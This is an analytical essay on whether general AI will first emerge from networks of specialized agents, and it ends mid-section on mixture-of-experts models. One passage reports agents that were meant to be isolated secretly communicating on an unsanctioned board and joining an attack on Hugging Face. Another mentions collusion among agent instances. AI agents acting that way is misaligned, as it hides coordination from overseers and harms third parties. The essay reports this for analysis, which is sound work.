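# Will general AI first emerge from networks of specialized agents?

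## What the claim says and who holds it

The patchwork AGI hypothesis holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will first appear in a group of AI systems that pass work to one another, while no member of the group is generally capable alone. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Most discussion of AGI has assumed instead that one company will train a single model that eventually becomes able to do nearly everything. Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues, all at Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory), set out the hypothesis under its present name in *Distributional AGI Safety*, published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026.

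The difference matters in practice because developers mostly test and correct AI one model at a time. Before a release, a company measures what its own model can do and trains it to refuse certain requests. If general ability arose from interactions among many companies' agents, no single company would have the whole system to test.

### Models, tools, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers set its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by training it on enormous amounts of text and then on narrower material, such as problems with checkable answers. The parameters normally stay fixed after that. In use, the model works only from its parameters and its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. A model by itself cannot look up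 today's weather, open a file or send a message.

A tool is a program or service that makes up for this, such as a search engine, a calculator or a database. Suppose the goal is to find out whether a train journey is cheaper on Thursday or Friday. Software around the model sends it the goal and a description of a fare-search tool. The model outputs a request, in an agreed format, for Thursday's fares. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a request for Friday's fares. This repeats until the model outputs an answer instead of a request. An agent is a language model in a loop like this, where each action can depend on the result of the one before.

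The surrounding software is called the harness, or scaffold. It runs tools, records earlier steps, selects which of them go back into the context window, and may start other agents, called sub-agents. The science writer Ananthaswamy (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*. Two agents that use the same model can therefore differ widely in what they can do.

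An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. It may be a few lines of fixed code or a language model that decides how to split the task. Companies now sell harnesses that do this. At its 2026 developer conference, Google showed one, Antigravity 2.0, building an operating system for under $1,000. According to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that would once have taken teams of engineers months. Google was demonstrating its own product, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the idea than as a measure of the system's ability.

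### Four ways to arrange them

Take someone who wants to plan a week in Lisbon for a family of four.

A single generalist is one model working without tools or other agents. If asked for a travel itinerary, it relies on what it learned in training, so it will mostly get the museums right but may give ticket prices that are two years old.

A generalist with tools is the same model in a harness. It searches for flights, checks the family's calendar, converts the currency, and changes the plan when it reads on the museum's website that the museum is closed on Mondays.

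In a swarm of copies, the harness starts a dozen instances of that model. One looks into flats in each district, a few more compare flights, and an orchestrating instance merges the findings. All the copies have the same strengths and blind spots. The family gains speed and a fresh context window for each copy.

The agents in a network of specialists differ in their models, training, tools or owners. For example, a family's assistant might plan a holiday by dealing with an airline's booking agent, a letting agency's agent, a translation model and a bank's payment agent. None of these specialists could plan the holiday, but the airline's agent can issue a ticket and the family's assistant cannot. Specialists may differ in skill, or only in what their owners allow them to do.

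### The hypothesis and its financial report

Tomašev and colleagues define AGI as a system able to perform "any task that humans can routinely perform". The next section compares this definition with others. Agents below that level are sub-AGI. The hypothesis is that general capability is "first manifested through coordination in groups of sub-AGI individual agents". The agents in a group have complementary skills and affordances (what their tools and permissions let them do).

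Their example is a report on a company's finances. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B, which has a search tool, for market news and the company's filings. Agent C, which specializes in parsing documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can execute code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then writes the summary. They stipulate that no single agent could produce the financial analysis alone.

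This is a thought experiment with no measurements behind it. The agents differ largely in what they can access, so Agent A might well write the same report alone if it had the search tool, the document parser and the means to run code. The example shows how agents could divide the work, but not whether the job requires them to.

The argument that general AI will emerge first from a group of agents starts from the unevenness of current models. A model may reason at doctoral level on a hard problem and then fail at a trivial one, and Tomašev and colleagues judge that no model or agent has come close to convincingly covering the full set of human abilities. They add that most models could not yet handle software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. That premise is now dated. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, a research organisation that measures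 how long a task AI can complete, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Models may still be uneven, since handling longer tasks does not by itself give them a wider range of abilities.

If agents' abilities are patchy, a group can cover one member's gaps with another's strengths. An agent passes each task to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tool for it, and if no agent can do it, the group breaks the task down further. Tomašev and colleagues think this lets a collective get around limits on any one system, such as the size of its context window and its narrow, specialised training data. Harnesses also make agents more specialised. For example, engineers building one for legal work write in legal knowledge and ways of reasoning, which often makes the agent somewhat worse at other tasks.

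Proponents emphasize the economic argument most. A frontier model, one of the most capable and expensive at a given time, costs too much for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper models that are good enough. Even if frontier models became far cheaper, a custom specialist might still be slightly cheaper. Demand therefore produces many cheap specialists and a market for routers, programs that send each request to the right one. On this view, AGI is "a state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mostly direct and verify the work.

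I have no quarrel with the economics as an account of why specialists will exist.

The low prices of specialists are weaker evidence about timing. A business that replaces a frontier model with a cheap specialist gets work done that the frontier model could already do, so the swap doesn't expand what AI can do. For a group of specialists to become general before any single model does, it has to succeed at tasks where the best single model fails, and low prices alone don't make that happen.

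Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to coordinate better than people do, because agents exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can in principle deal with every member directly, without middle managers. Shared protocols would let agents find and call tools and other agents. How quickly the network becomes dense depends on the cost of deploying agents. If integration stays awkward and expensive, the network stays sparse and general ability comes later. If shared protocols bring the cost near zero, the network could grow faster than people build safeguards for it.

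Nobody has to plan the result. Abilities might accumulate slowly, or jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could even form with no central orchestrator, as agents borrow skills from one another or buy them in a market. They would still count a network that includes humans as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hire humans only for narrow expert jobs or physical work. They propose confining such agents to controlled virtual markets with audit trails, reputation systems and human oversight.

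A report of 1 December 2026 on a Russian technology site, *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (roughly, "Google DeepMind scientists propose preparing a defence against collective superintelligence"), describes a publication on patchwork AGI by five Google DeepMind researchers, including Tomašev and Simon Osindero. The number of authors, the hypothesis and the reasons for it all match *Distributional AGI Safety*. The safety scheme differs, with three levels in the report (detection, containment and accountability) and four layers in the paper, beginning with the design of the market. The report gives no title for the publication, and it is unconfirmed whether it describes a new text or loosely retells the old one. The report changes little about the hypothesis itself. The researchers reportedly concede that there is no convincing evidence yet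 of a collective with the breadth of general intelligence, and that AGI may arrive as a single model after all. *Distributional AGI Safety* was similarly cautious, claiming that AGI "may initially emerge" as a patchwork.

### Four assertions that can fail separately

The hypothesis bundles together four assertions, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for all.

The competence assertion is that a group of agents can be generally capable when no member is. Termite colonies offer limited support. Ananthaswamy cites termites a few millimetres long whose colonies build nests six or seven metres high, but a colony excels at only a few things, and general competence requires breadth. The assertion would fail if errors and coordination overhead cancelled the gains as groups took on more varied work, or if every member lacked the same ability and no way of organizing them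 could supply it.

The word "first" in the claim means that a network of agents becomes general before any single model does. Advances in single models also improve the networks built from them, so a network needs a large enough lead over single models to become general noticeably earlier.

The specialist assertion is that the network's members have different and complementary abilities. It would be false if a swarm of copies reached general competence first. Tomašev and colleagues do not hold to it very firmly, since they list as one advantage of digital agents that they may be copies of a single base model.

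The no-designer assertion is that the whole can form without anyone having designed it. It is the most modest of the four assertions because it claims only a possibility, and an incident in July 2026 gives it some support. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ananthaswamy, citing a report by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, leaves open whether the agents could do together what none could have done alone. Nobody had designed the group, but it worked in one field, and in his account each agent was a harness with access to a frontier model, which resembles a swarm more than a network of specialists.

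Suppose a laboratory released a product in which hundreds of instances of its newest model, coordinated by its own orchestrator, could do any desk job, while a single instance could not. The claims about competence and priority would be true, but the claim that the agents are specialists would be false. The worry that nobody can test the whole system would mostly not apply, because the laboratory could test the product before selling it.

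### Minsky, Bostrom and Drexler

The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents. Each agent does "some simple thing that needs no mind or thought at all" (quoted in Ananthaswamy), and intelligence results when agents join in the right ways. Minsky was explaining how any mind works, including a human one. His agents are far simpler than a language model, and together they make up one mind. A single neural network with many internal parts would fit his account as well as a network of separate programs would, so the book supports the competence assertion but gives no reason to expect either kind of system to come first.

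In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could surpass human intellect. It could do what a human mind does but much faster, it could think better, or it could combine many lesser intellects whose joint performance, across very general fields, far exceeds that of anything that exists. He called the third collective superintelligence and thought it would do best on problems that divide into parts which different members can solve in parallel and check independently. That condition matters for agents too, because much work does not divide this way. Bostrom was writing about intelligence beyond human level, and the lesser intellects could themselves be human minds, so he did not claim that a group would become general before its members.

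K. Eric Drexler came much closer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Tomašev and colleagues cite it as a precedent and summarise it as the view that superintelligent capabilities will more likely come from coordinating modular, task-bounded services than from one monolithic agent. Drexler argued that research and business ordinarily produce services with limited scope, because buyers want particular tasks done, such as a translation or a circuit design, and developers train and test systems on such tasks. Improving AI also consists of separate tasks, including designing architectures, preparing data and running tests, and progress speeds up as developers automate them, without any system that rewrites itself. Drexler also distinguished the ability to learn from competence already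 acquired. He argued that a collection of narrow services can be general if it includes the service of creating new services, because it can then meet any new demand. A unified agent that does everything would therefore add little and be harder to control.

Drexler's argument concerns both which kind of system comes first and whether it is made of specialists. But he wrote just before general-purpose language models came to dominate the field. Much of what firms now sell as separate services, such as translators and coding assistants, can run on one model with different instructions and tools. Buyers wanted systems for bounded tasks, as Drexler expected, but developers found that one broadly trained model could do many of them.

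### The social version

James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and two colleagues from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team reached a similar position from evolution and social science. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also published in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) hold that the picture of one titanic mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong". They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new social unit, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy, and write that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

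Their evidence from AI comes from a study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers found that these steps resembled a conversation among several perspectives that questioned and corrected one another, which they called a "society of thought". From experiments that primed and amplified this pattern, they concluded that it was a cause of the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. They also report that base models shifted towards this style when training rewarded them only for correct answers.

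If the finding holds up, it shows that debate helps reasoning, but also that one model can conduct the debate by itself. This weakens the finding as evidence for networks, because it suggests that training can give a single system the benefits of a group. The evolutionary argument has a similar gap. An ape cannot enlarge its brain or copy a skill from a neighbour's, so animals had to rely mainly on groups to become more capable, but a developer can enlarge a model and train it on whatever its rivals do well.

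Evans and colleagues expect a different future from Tomašev's, with mixed societies of billions of people and eventually trillions of agents. An agent with a hard problem would split into copies, give them subtasks and recombine the results, so the copies would specialize as they worked. Evans and colleagues also doubt that "human scale" is a clear threshold, because human intelligence is already collective. If they are right, it is less clear what it would mean for one system to cross that threshold first.

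Two of the three authors returned to the theme in September. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) write that AGI may arrive "through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model". This wording supports the claim that networks can reach general intelligence and tentatively comes close to the claim that they will do so first. Neely (2026), an Australian adviser on technology governance, quotes more of the essay in the commentary *Agent networks*. According to the essay as Neely presents it, an agent only looks like a single thing. It is really several models, with their tools and stored memories, that combine temporarily and recombine as the context changes. The intelligence of agent networks will lie in the rules, procedures and feedback of the scaffold. Neely reports that the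 essay also claims orchestration harnesses can often outperform single models that are nominally smarter. That claim can be tested, but the result depends heavily on whether both sides get the same computing budget.

These recent statements all come from people at Google or Google DeepMind, or from their co-authors. They are not the company's position. The DeepMind Institute presents its essays as conversation starters that should not be read as Google's official view.

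### Those who expect otherwise

Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, gave the bluntest version of the opposing view in April 2026. He told Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that "it is going to go to AGI." According to The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*, he was speaking of OpenAI's GPT reasoning models. In the same period he said he was "basically 70 to 80% there," a figure that Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, contrasted with the view of a cognitive scientist who thinks AGI is nowhere close. OpenAI had just committed resources to Brockman's belief by abandoning video generation to concentrate on its core models. Still, his claim is a forecast, and he has a commercial interest in it. He was also arguing about which architecture suffices, not about groups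 of agents, so his remarks conflict with the patchwork hypothesis only on which route will reach AGI first.

People can doubt Brockman without accepting patchwork AGI. The Decoder names Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, as prominent critics of the idea that language models alone will reach human level. Hassabis, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, thinks AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs", possibly continual learning, better memory, or longer or more efficient context windows. He expects research to remove these shortcomings, while Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of agents working around some of them.

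Another objection is that a general model may itself learn the orchestrator's skill of coordinating a patchwork of agents. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design organisations of agents carefully, much as they build companies. He withdrew that prediction in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, writing that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do".

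Google DeepMind has also produced an account in which general AI comes before the network of agents. *Что будет после AGI* (2026) ("What comes after AGI") reports in Russian on an essay in which Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models, new technical paradigms, coordination among many agents, and AI that improves itself. The collectives he describes are millions of instances of a system that is already general. Genewein expects them to achieve things no single instance could, but he warns that coordination losses grow with the number of instances and that errors, manipulation and collusion can spread among them.

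His projections also affect the economic argument for specialists. He estimates that if present trends last, an intellectual task that needs $1 billion of computing today might need $1,000 worth in ten years. At such prices, few buyers would have much reason to avoid a frontier model for everyday work. But specialists would get cheaper at the same rate, and even a small difference in price could still decide which model a firm uses for a task it runs millions of times a day.

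## Deciding what counts as general intelligence in a group of models

After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived." Greg Brockman, who in April had put progress toward AGI at 70 to 80 percent, now said, "I do think we're there." Neither man gave a definition or a test. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. The Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed proposals ranging from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten hard tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

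Anyone assessing a group of models for general intelligence must also decide whether to assess one model or the whole group. The Society faced this choice when OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. The Society concluded that abilities shown across several systems are not necessarily Astra's. That is correct about Astra, but a defender of patchwork AGI would reply that the two models had the abilities between them, and that the hypothesis is about combined abilities.

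### Which definitions fit a group

Whether a group of models counts as general intelligence depends largely on what the definition applies to. Tomašev and colleagues call AGI a general-purpose AI "system", and a system can have many parts, so a network that could do any task people routinely do would qualify. Google DeepMind's older framework, *Levels of AGI* (2023), also grades systems. It separates the breadth of a system's abilities from how well the system performs, so a superb chess program ranks high on performance and low on breadth. A thousand such specialists, counted together, might rank high on both. It is harder to say how much breadth is enough. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd finds the 2023 wording, "a wide range" of tasks, too vague.

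In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) borrow that framework's "Competent AGI" level, which they take to mean the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They describe an AGI as "a system that is roughly as intelligent as a single human", so a group may qualify if it roughly matches one person. They are more explicit about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far surpasses people in virtually every field, writing that one ASI "may consist of a collective of millions of instances". They don't try to separate individuals from collectives, but require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts, a standard so high that the distinction hardly matters. This doesn't help at the human level, where a crowd of weak agents and one good model might both come close to the standard.

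OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. The plural "systems" could mean that each system must outperform humans at most of this work, or that the systems must do so together. "Highly autonomous" is more useful, because it excludes a network that people have to steer. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly also set a financial threshold, that OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. A profit threshold can't show whether a group of models is generally intelligent, because a hundred narrow products can earn as much as one general model.

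Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the most abstract definition. Buteau, in *Lessons from Shane Legg*, quotes their summary: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is any rule that turns what has happened so far into a next action, and it need not contain a language model. In mathematical form the score of an agent π is

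Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, where an environment is a task with its own rules and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so simpler environments carry more weight.

The formula applies to π whatever is inside it, so it can score a group of models. Suppose a router passes each task to whichever of several models would do best at it. The group then earns the highest reward any member could earn on each task, so its score is at least as high as the best member's, and higher if no single member is best at every task. The members don't need to cooperate, but the router must always choose correctly. The formula also ignores how much computation π uses, and nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the sum includes infinitely many tasks and K is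 uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues use the formula as a conceptual anchor and set no numerical threshold for AGI.

Legg and Hutter's measure suits some groups of agents better than others. Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways in which agents below the level of AGI could achieve more together. They might form something like a corporation, which acts as one entity and pursues its own goals. They might also interact like traders in a financial market, where prices combine what many participants know although nobody intends the overall result. An examiner can give a corporation a task and collect its answer. Because a market has no goal and produces no single answer, the examiner would have to test it as a customer does, by posting a request with a budget and seeing what comes back.

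Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a standard that is harder for groups to meet. They define AGI as "an AI" that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It does not have to match "a superhuman aggregate" of what all well-educated people know and can do. Strictly, this limits what a candidate must match and leaves open whether the candidate can itself be an aggregate, but their method tends to count against groups. They divide human cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. They then test the underlying abilities directly, because a system might solve broader tasks through "compensatory strategies". A model that cannot see and passes a picture to another model is arguably using such a strategy.

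François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, defines general intelligence by the ability to learn. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* follows his approach. By its definition, an AGI could learn everything that people can learn, and would be no less efficient at learning it. A group of models can meet this definition as well as a single model can, but the skills it already has don't count, however many there are. A network of ten thousand specialists would still have to learn a new skill about as efficiently as a person does.

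### Adding up the Hendrycks scores

Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. By August 2026 they had published totals on their website for only two models, GPT-4 (27%) and GPT-5 (57%). Both models are now old, but their scores are still good enough to show what happens when someone combines models.

In the table below, the fourth column shows a hypothetical group that contains both models and always uses the better one. The last column adds an imaginary perfect specialist for every domain except long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

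| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Better of the two | With perfect specialists, except for storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
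| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 57 | 90 |

Adding GPT-4 to GPT-5 gains nothing, because GPT-5 equals or beats it in every domain. A group outscores its best member only if another member is better at something. If two models had reached the same score in one domain through different narrow skills, a finer calculation could find a small gain. Adding an ideal speech model and an ideal image model to GPT-5 would raise the total to 67%. Even the fantasy group reaches only 90%, because its members all lack some of the same abilities.

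Whether long-term storage has to stay at zero depends on who or what belongs to the group. A database can hold a list of words for a month and return it perfectly, so it would probably pass the tests of verbatim recall. Other tests in that domain are harder to satisfy with a file, such as keeping to a person's corrections over time without a reminder, or retaining a procedure and carrying it out on cue. Genewein and colleagues mention another way for AI to learn collectively, in which developers or the system itself train a specialist on recorded experience and then start as many copies as they need. If the developers do this, the group gains a skill the way a firm does when its owner hires someone.

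The sums also leave out tasks that need several abilities at once. Suppose a colleague demonstrates a customs form over a video call. She points at a box, says "this one is different for Norway", and asks the group to fill in the next forty forms. One model transcribes her speech, another describes the screen, and a third reads both accounts and fills in the forms. The group could fail even if every member had a perfect score, because neither the transcript nor the description of the screen records which box she pointed at. Hendrycks and colleagues include some tests that cross domains, such as answering questions about a long video, but nobody can infer a group's result on them from its members' separate scores.

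### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests the learning that Chollet has in mind. Its turn-based puzzle games come with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Before launch, ARC Prize watched about 500 members of the public play and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. Scores measure efficiency against that baseline. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

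In September, ARC Prize reported two best scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of about $19,000.

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model chooses which notes to carry forward and loses the rest of its thinking. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long records instead of cutting them, a step called compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose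 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

The Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two features, and they affect its score more than reasoning effort does. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter. That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

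OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% as the model's score. Strictly, neither this score nor the lower one measures the model alone, because it cannot play a game without a program that shows it the board and passes on its moves. The lower score measures Astra in a minimal harness that every company's model shares, so it is the right one for comparing models. The higher score measures Astra with the memory features that OpenAI trained it to use and sells with it.

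ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which test condition is more revealing. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where the model alone decides what to write down. OpenAI argues that removing a model's reasoning after each move tests it under conditions it never faces in actual use. I think OpenAI has the better case, at least when models are compared with people, because the human players could remember their earlier thoughts.

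In judging the patchwork hypothesis, both scores count toward the single generalist. Retained reasoning and compaction let Astra use its own earlier work, and neither adds a specialist with an ability Astra lacks. If someone had compared a group of agents in a well-made harness with Astra in the standard one, up to 37 points of the group's apparent advantage might have come from memory.

ARC Prize tried a third arrangement, called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find paths, another to handle combat and a third to model the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. That is fair when comparing Astra with people, but Astra wrote those programs during the test, which shows more ability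 than using ready-made tools would.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work outside a benchmark lacks.

### When people are part of the network

A loose definition makes it trivially true that collective AGI exists. RAND's policy paper *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* says that "a distributed superintelligence is already here" because models and agents together have capabilities that no single model has. Any two models with different strengths pass that test. A chess program and a translation program can together play chess and translate, which neither can do alone, but nobody would call the pair superintelligent.

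General intelligence is even easier to achieve if the network includes people. A car company whose staff use AI assistants can design an engine, negotiate with a union, defend a lawsuit and run a canteen. If the company counts as a network of agents, such networks have had general intelligence for some time, and AI contributed little of it. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably "trivializes" the idea, since AGI or even superintelligence may be easy to achieve with a person in the loop.

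They count a network of agents and people as general intelligence, in a weaker sense, only if the agents alone set the objectives and coordinate the work, while people do only narrow expert jobs or physical tasks. For example, a group of agents that runs a small export business would qualify in this sense if it chooses the products, finds buyers and arranges shipping, and pays a warehouse crew to pack boxes and a lawyer to answer one question about sanctions. A consulting firm in which agents write every page would not qualify if a partner decides which questions to investigate and sends back drafts that miss the point. The partner may work for only an hour a week, so hours are a poor measure of the human contribution.

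The rule fails, however, when a narrow task is the decisive one. Suppose that agents propose a hundred proofs and pay a mathematician to say which is correct. Her job is small and specialized, and the agents set the goal, but the ability to recognize a sound proof is hers, so the network should get no credit for it. Hiring people for physical work would not count against the network under a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which deliberately leaves out motor skills.

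Genewein and colleagues offer a cleaner test, although they devised it for superintelligence and then chose not to adopt it. Under this test, a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. An examiner can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by running the network with and without its human experts and seeing which tasks fail when they are absent. If the network still reaches the required level in every domain, the experts were helpful but not necessary.

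I would be careful with the requirement that agents set the objectives, because we don't expect a single model to choose its own tasks before we call it general, and we should hold a group to the same standard. A person outside the network can give it a task. Human involvement casts doubt on the group's generality when a person inside the network divides up the task, chooses between proposed solutions or rescues a failing attempt.

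### One person, many people or the best model

A group can also look general because it is compared unfairly. If a thousand agents review ten thousand papers faster than one researcher, the group's size may explain the whole result, since a thousand people with a sensible plan would also have been faster.

Genewein and colleagues propose that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do it perhaps ten times faster. They allow the experts only the technology of 2010, because otherwise people could in principle win any contest by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task. Tests for AGI have a milder form of the same problem, since a person with a search engine and a few AI agents can do far more than the same person without them. An examiner therefore has to say which tools the human comparator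 may use.

Human scores can also be aggregates. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, but it bases the baseline for each level only on the players who completed that level. OpenAI, which had an interest in a low human figure, estimated from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. So Astra, a single model, was compared with the successful players on every level, which is a higher standard than a typical adult.

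One adult seems the right comparison for deciding whether a group of models is general, because generality is about the range of abilities. An ordinary person can learn a board game, follow a story and plan a journey. A thousand people do these things more often and know more between them, but they have mostly the same kinds of ability. For claims about speed or volume, such as that the group produces more work than people do, the comparison should be with a team of people who have the same money and time.

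Cost can considerably change the comparison between agents and people. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, so the $18,817 it spent on Astra's best run would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. The expense does not make Astra less able, but a group of agents that reached the human level only by spending a thousand times what a person costs would hardly fit Tomašev and colleagues' economic account, in which networks grow because they are cheap.

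Testing whether general AI emerges first from networks requires a third comparison, with the best single model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognizing a patchwork AGI by its ability to routinely "solve tasks that no individual constituent agent can solve alone", across enough cognitive domains to meet some threshold for general intelligence. "Routinely" usefully excludes lucky runs, but the comparison covers only the network's own members. Ten weak agents might achieve together what none of them could do separately, while a frontier model outside the network does all of it on its own. Bratton and colleagues' comparison with "any one model" is better for this purpose. Outperforming every existing model is not by itself evidence of generality, because a group can do that and still be unable to do half of what people do.

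### A rule for judging a group

These problems suggest five decisions to make before testing a group.

1. List the members. The list includes every model, tool, database and person that can contribute. The group may recruit from outside during the test only if it finds and engages the newcomer itself, and the examiner then adds the newcomer to the list. The harness also goes on the list, since memory alone can be worth 37 points.

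2. Limit the human share. People may set the task, do physical work and judge the finished result. If a person inside the group supplies a decision or a cognitive skill, the group fails that task unless it can succeed again without that person.

3. Fix the budget. Set a limit on money and time for each task, and give the best single model the same limit, with tools and memory features as good as the group's.

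4. Require breadth. The group should reach the level of one well-educated adult in each cognitive domain, and also on tasks that combine several domains. A high average must not hide a zero. Success should be repeatable.

5. Include something new. Some tasks should require a skill that the examiner has good reason to think no member has, with a human's amount of practice allowed. The examiner should return later to see whether the group has kept the skill.

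A group that meets these conditions is generally intelligent for practical purposes, whatever it consists of. It is a patchwork AGI only if every member fails when tested alone. The hypothesis that such a group will come first is right only if the best single model outside the group fails too. The answer can depend on how the examiner draws up the list in the first step, because a single model may already contain many specialized parts.

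## Telling a network of agents from a single model with parts

Many of the largest language models contain small networks called experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) note in *EMO* that DeepSeek-V3 has hundreds of them in each layer. If each expert counted as an agent, a single model would already be a network of specialists, and the patchwork hypothesis would be true by definition. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires a way to tell the parts of one model from separate agents.

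### How a mixture-of-experts model works

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers and updates that list in dozens of layers. Part of each layer, the feed-forward network, transforms each token's numbers separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small learned gate that selects a few of them for each token.

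The gate gives every expert i a score s_i for the token's numbers x. It converts the scores into probabilities, keeps the k most probable experts, and adds up their outputs E_i(x), weighted by probability:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

y = Σ p_i × E_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The probabilities are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If k is 2, the output is 0.64 × E₁(x) + 0.24 × E₂(x), and the other two experts are not run. The next layer does the same with its own gate and experts. Wang and colleagues' model runs 8 of its 128 experts for each token, so only about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters are active at a time. This lets developers build a bigger model without running all of it for every token.

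Developers don't normally assign subjects to the experts. The gate and the experts learn together to predict the next token. Developers usually add a penalty that pushes the gate to spread tokens evenly, because otherwise it tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained.

### What the experts learn

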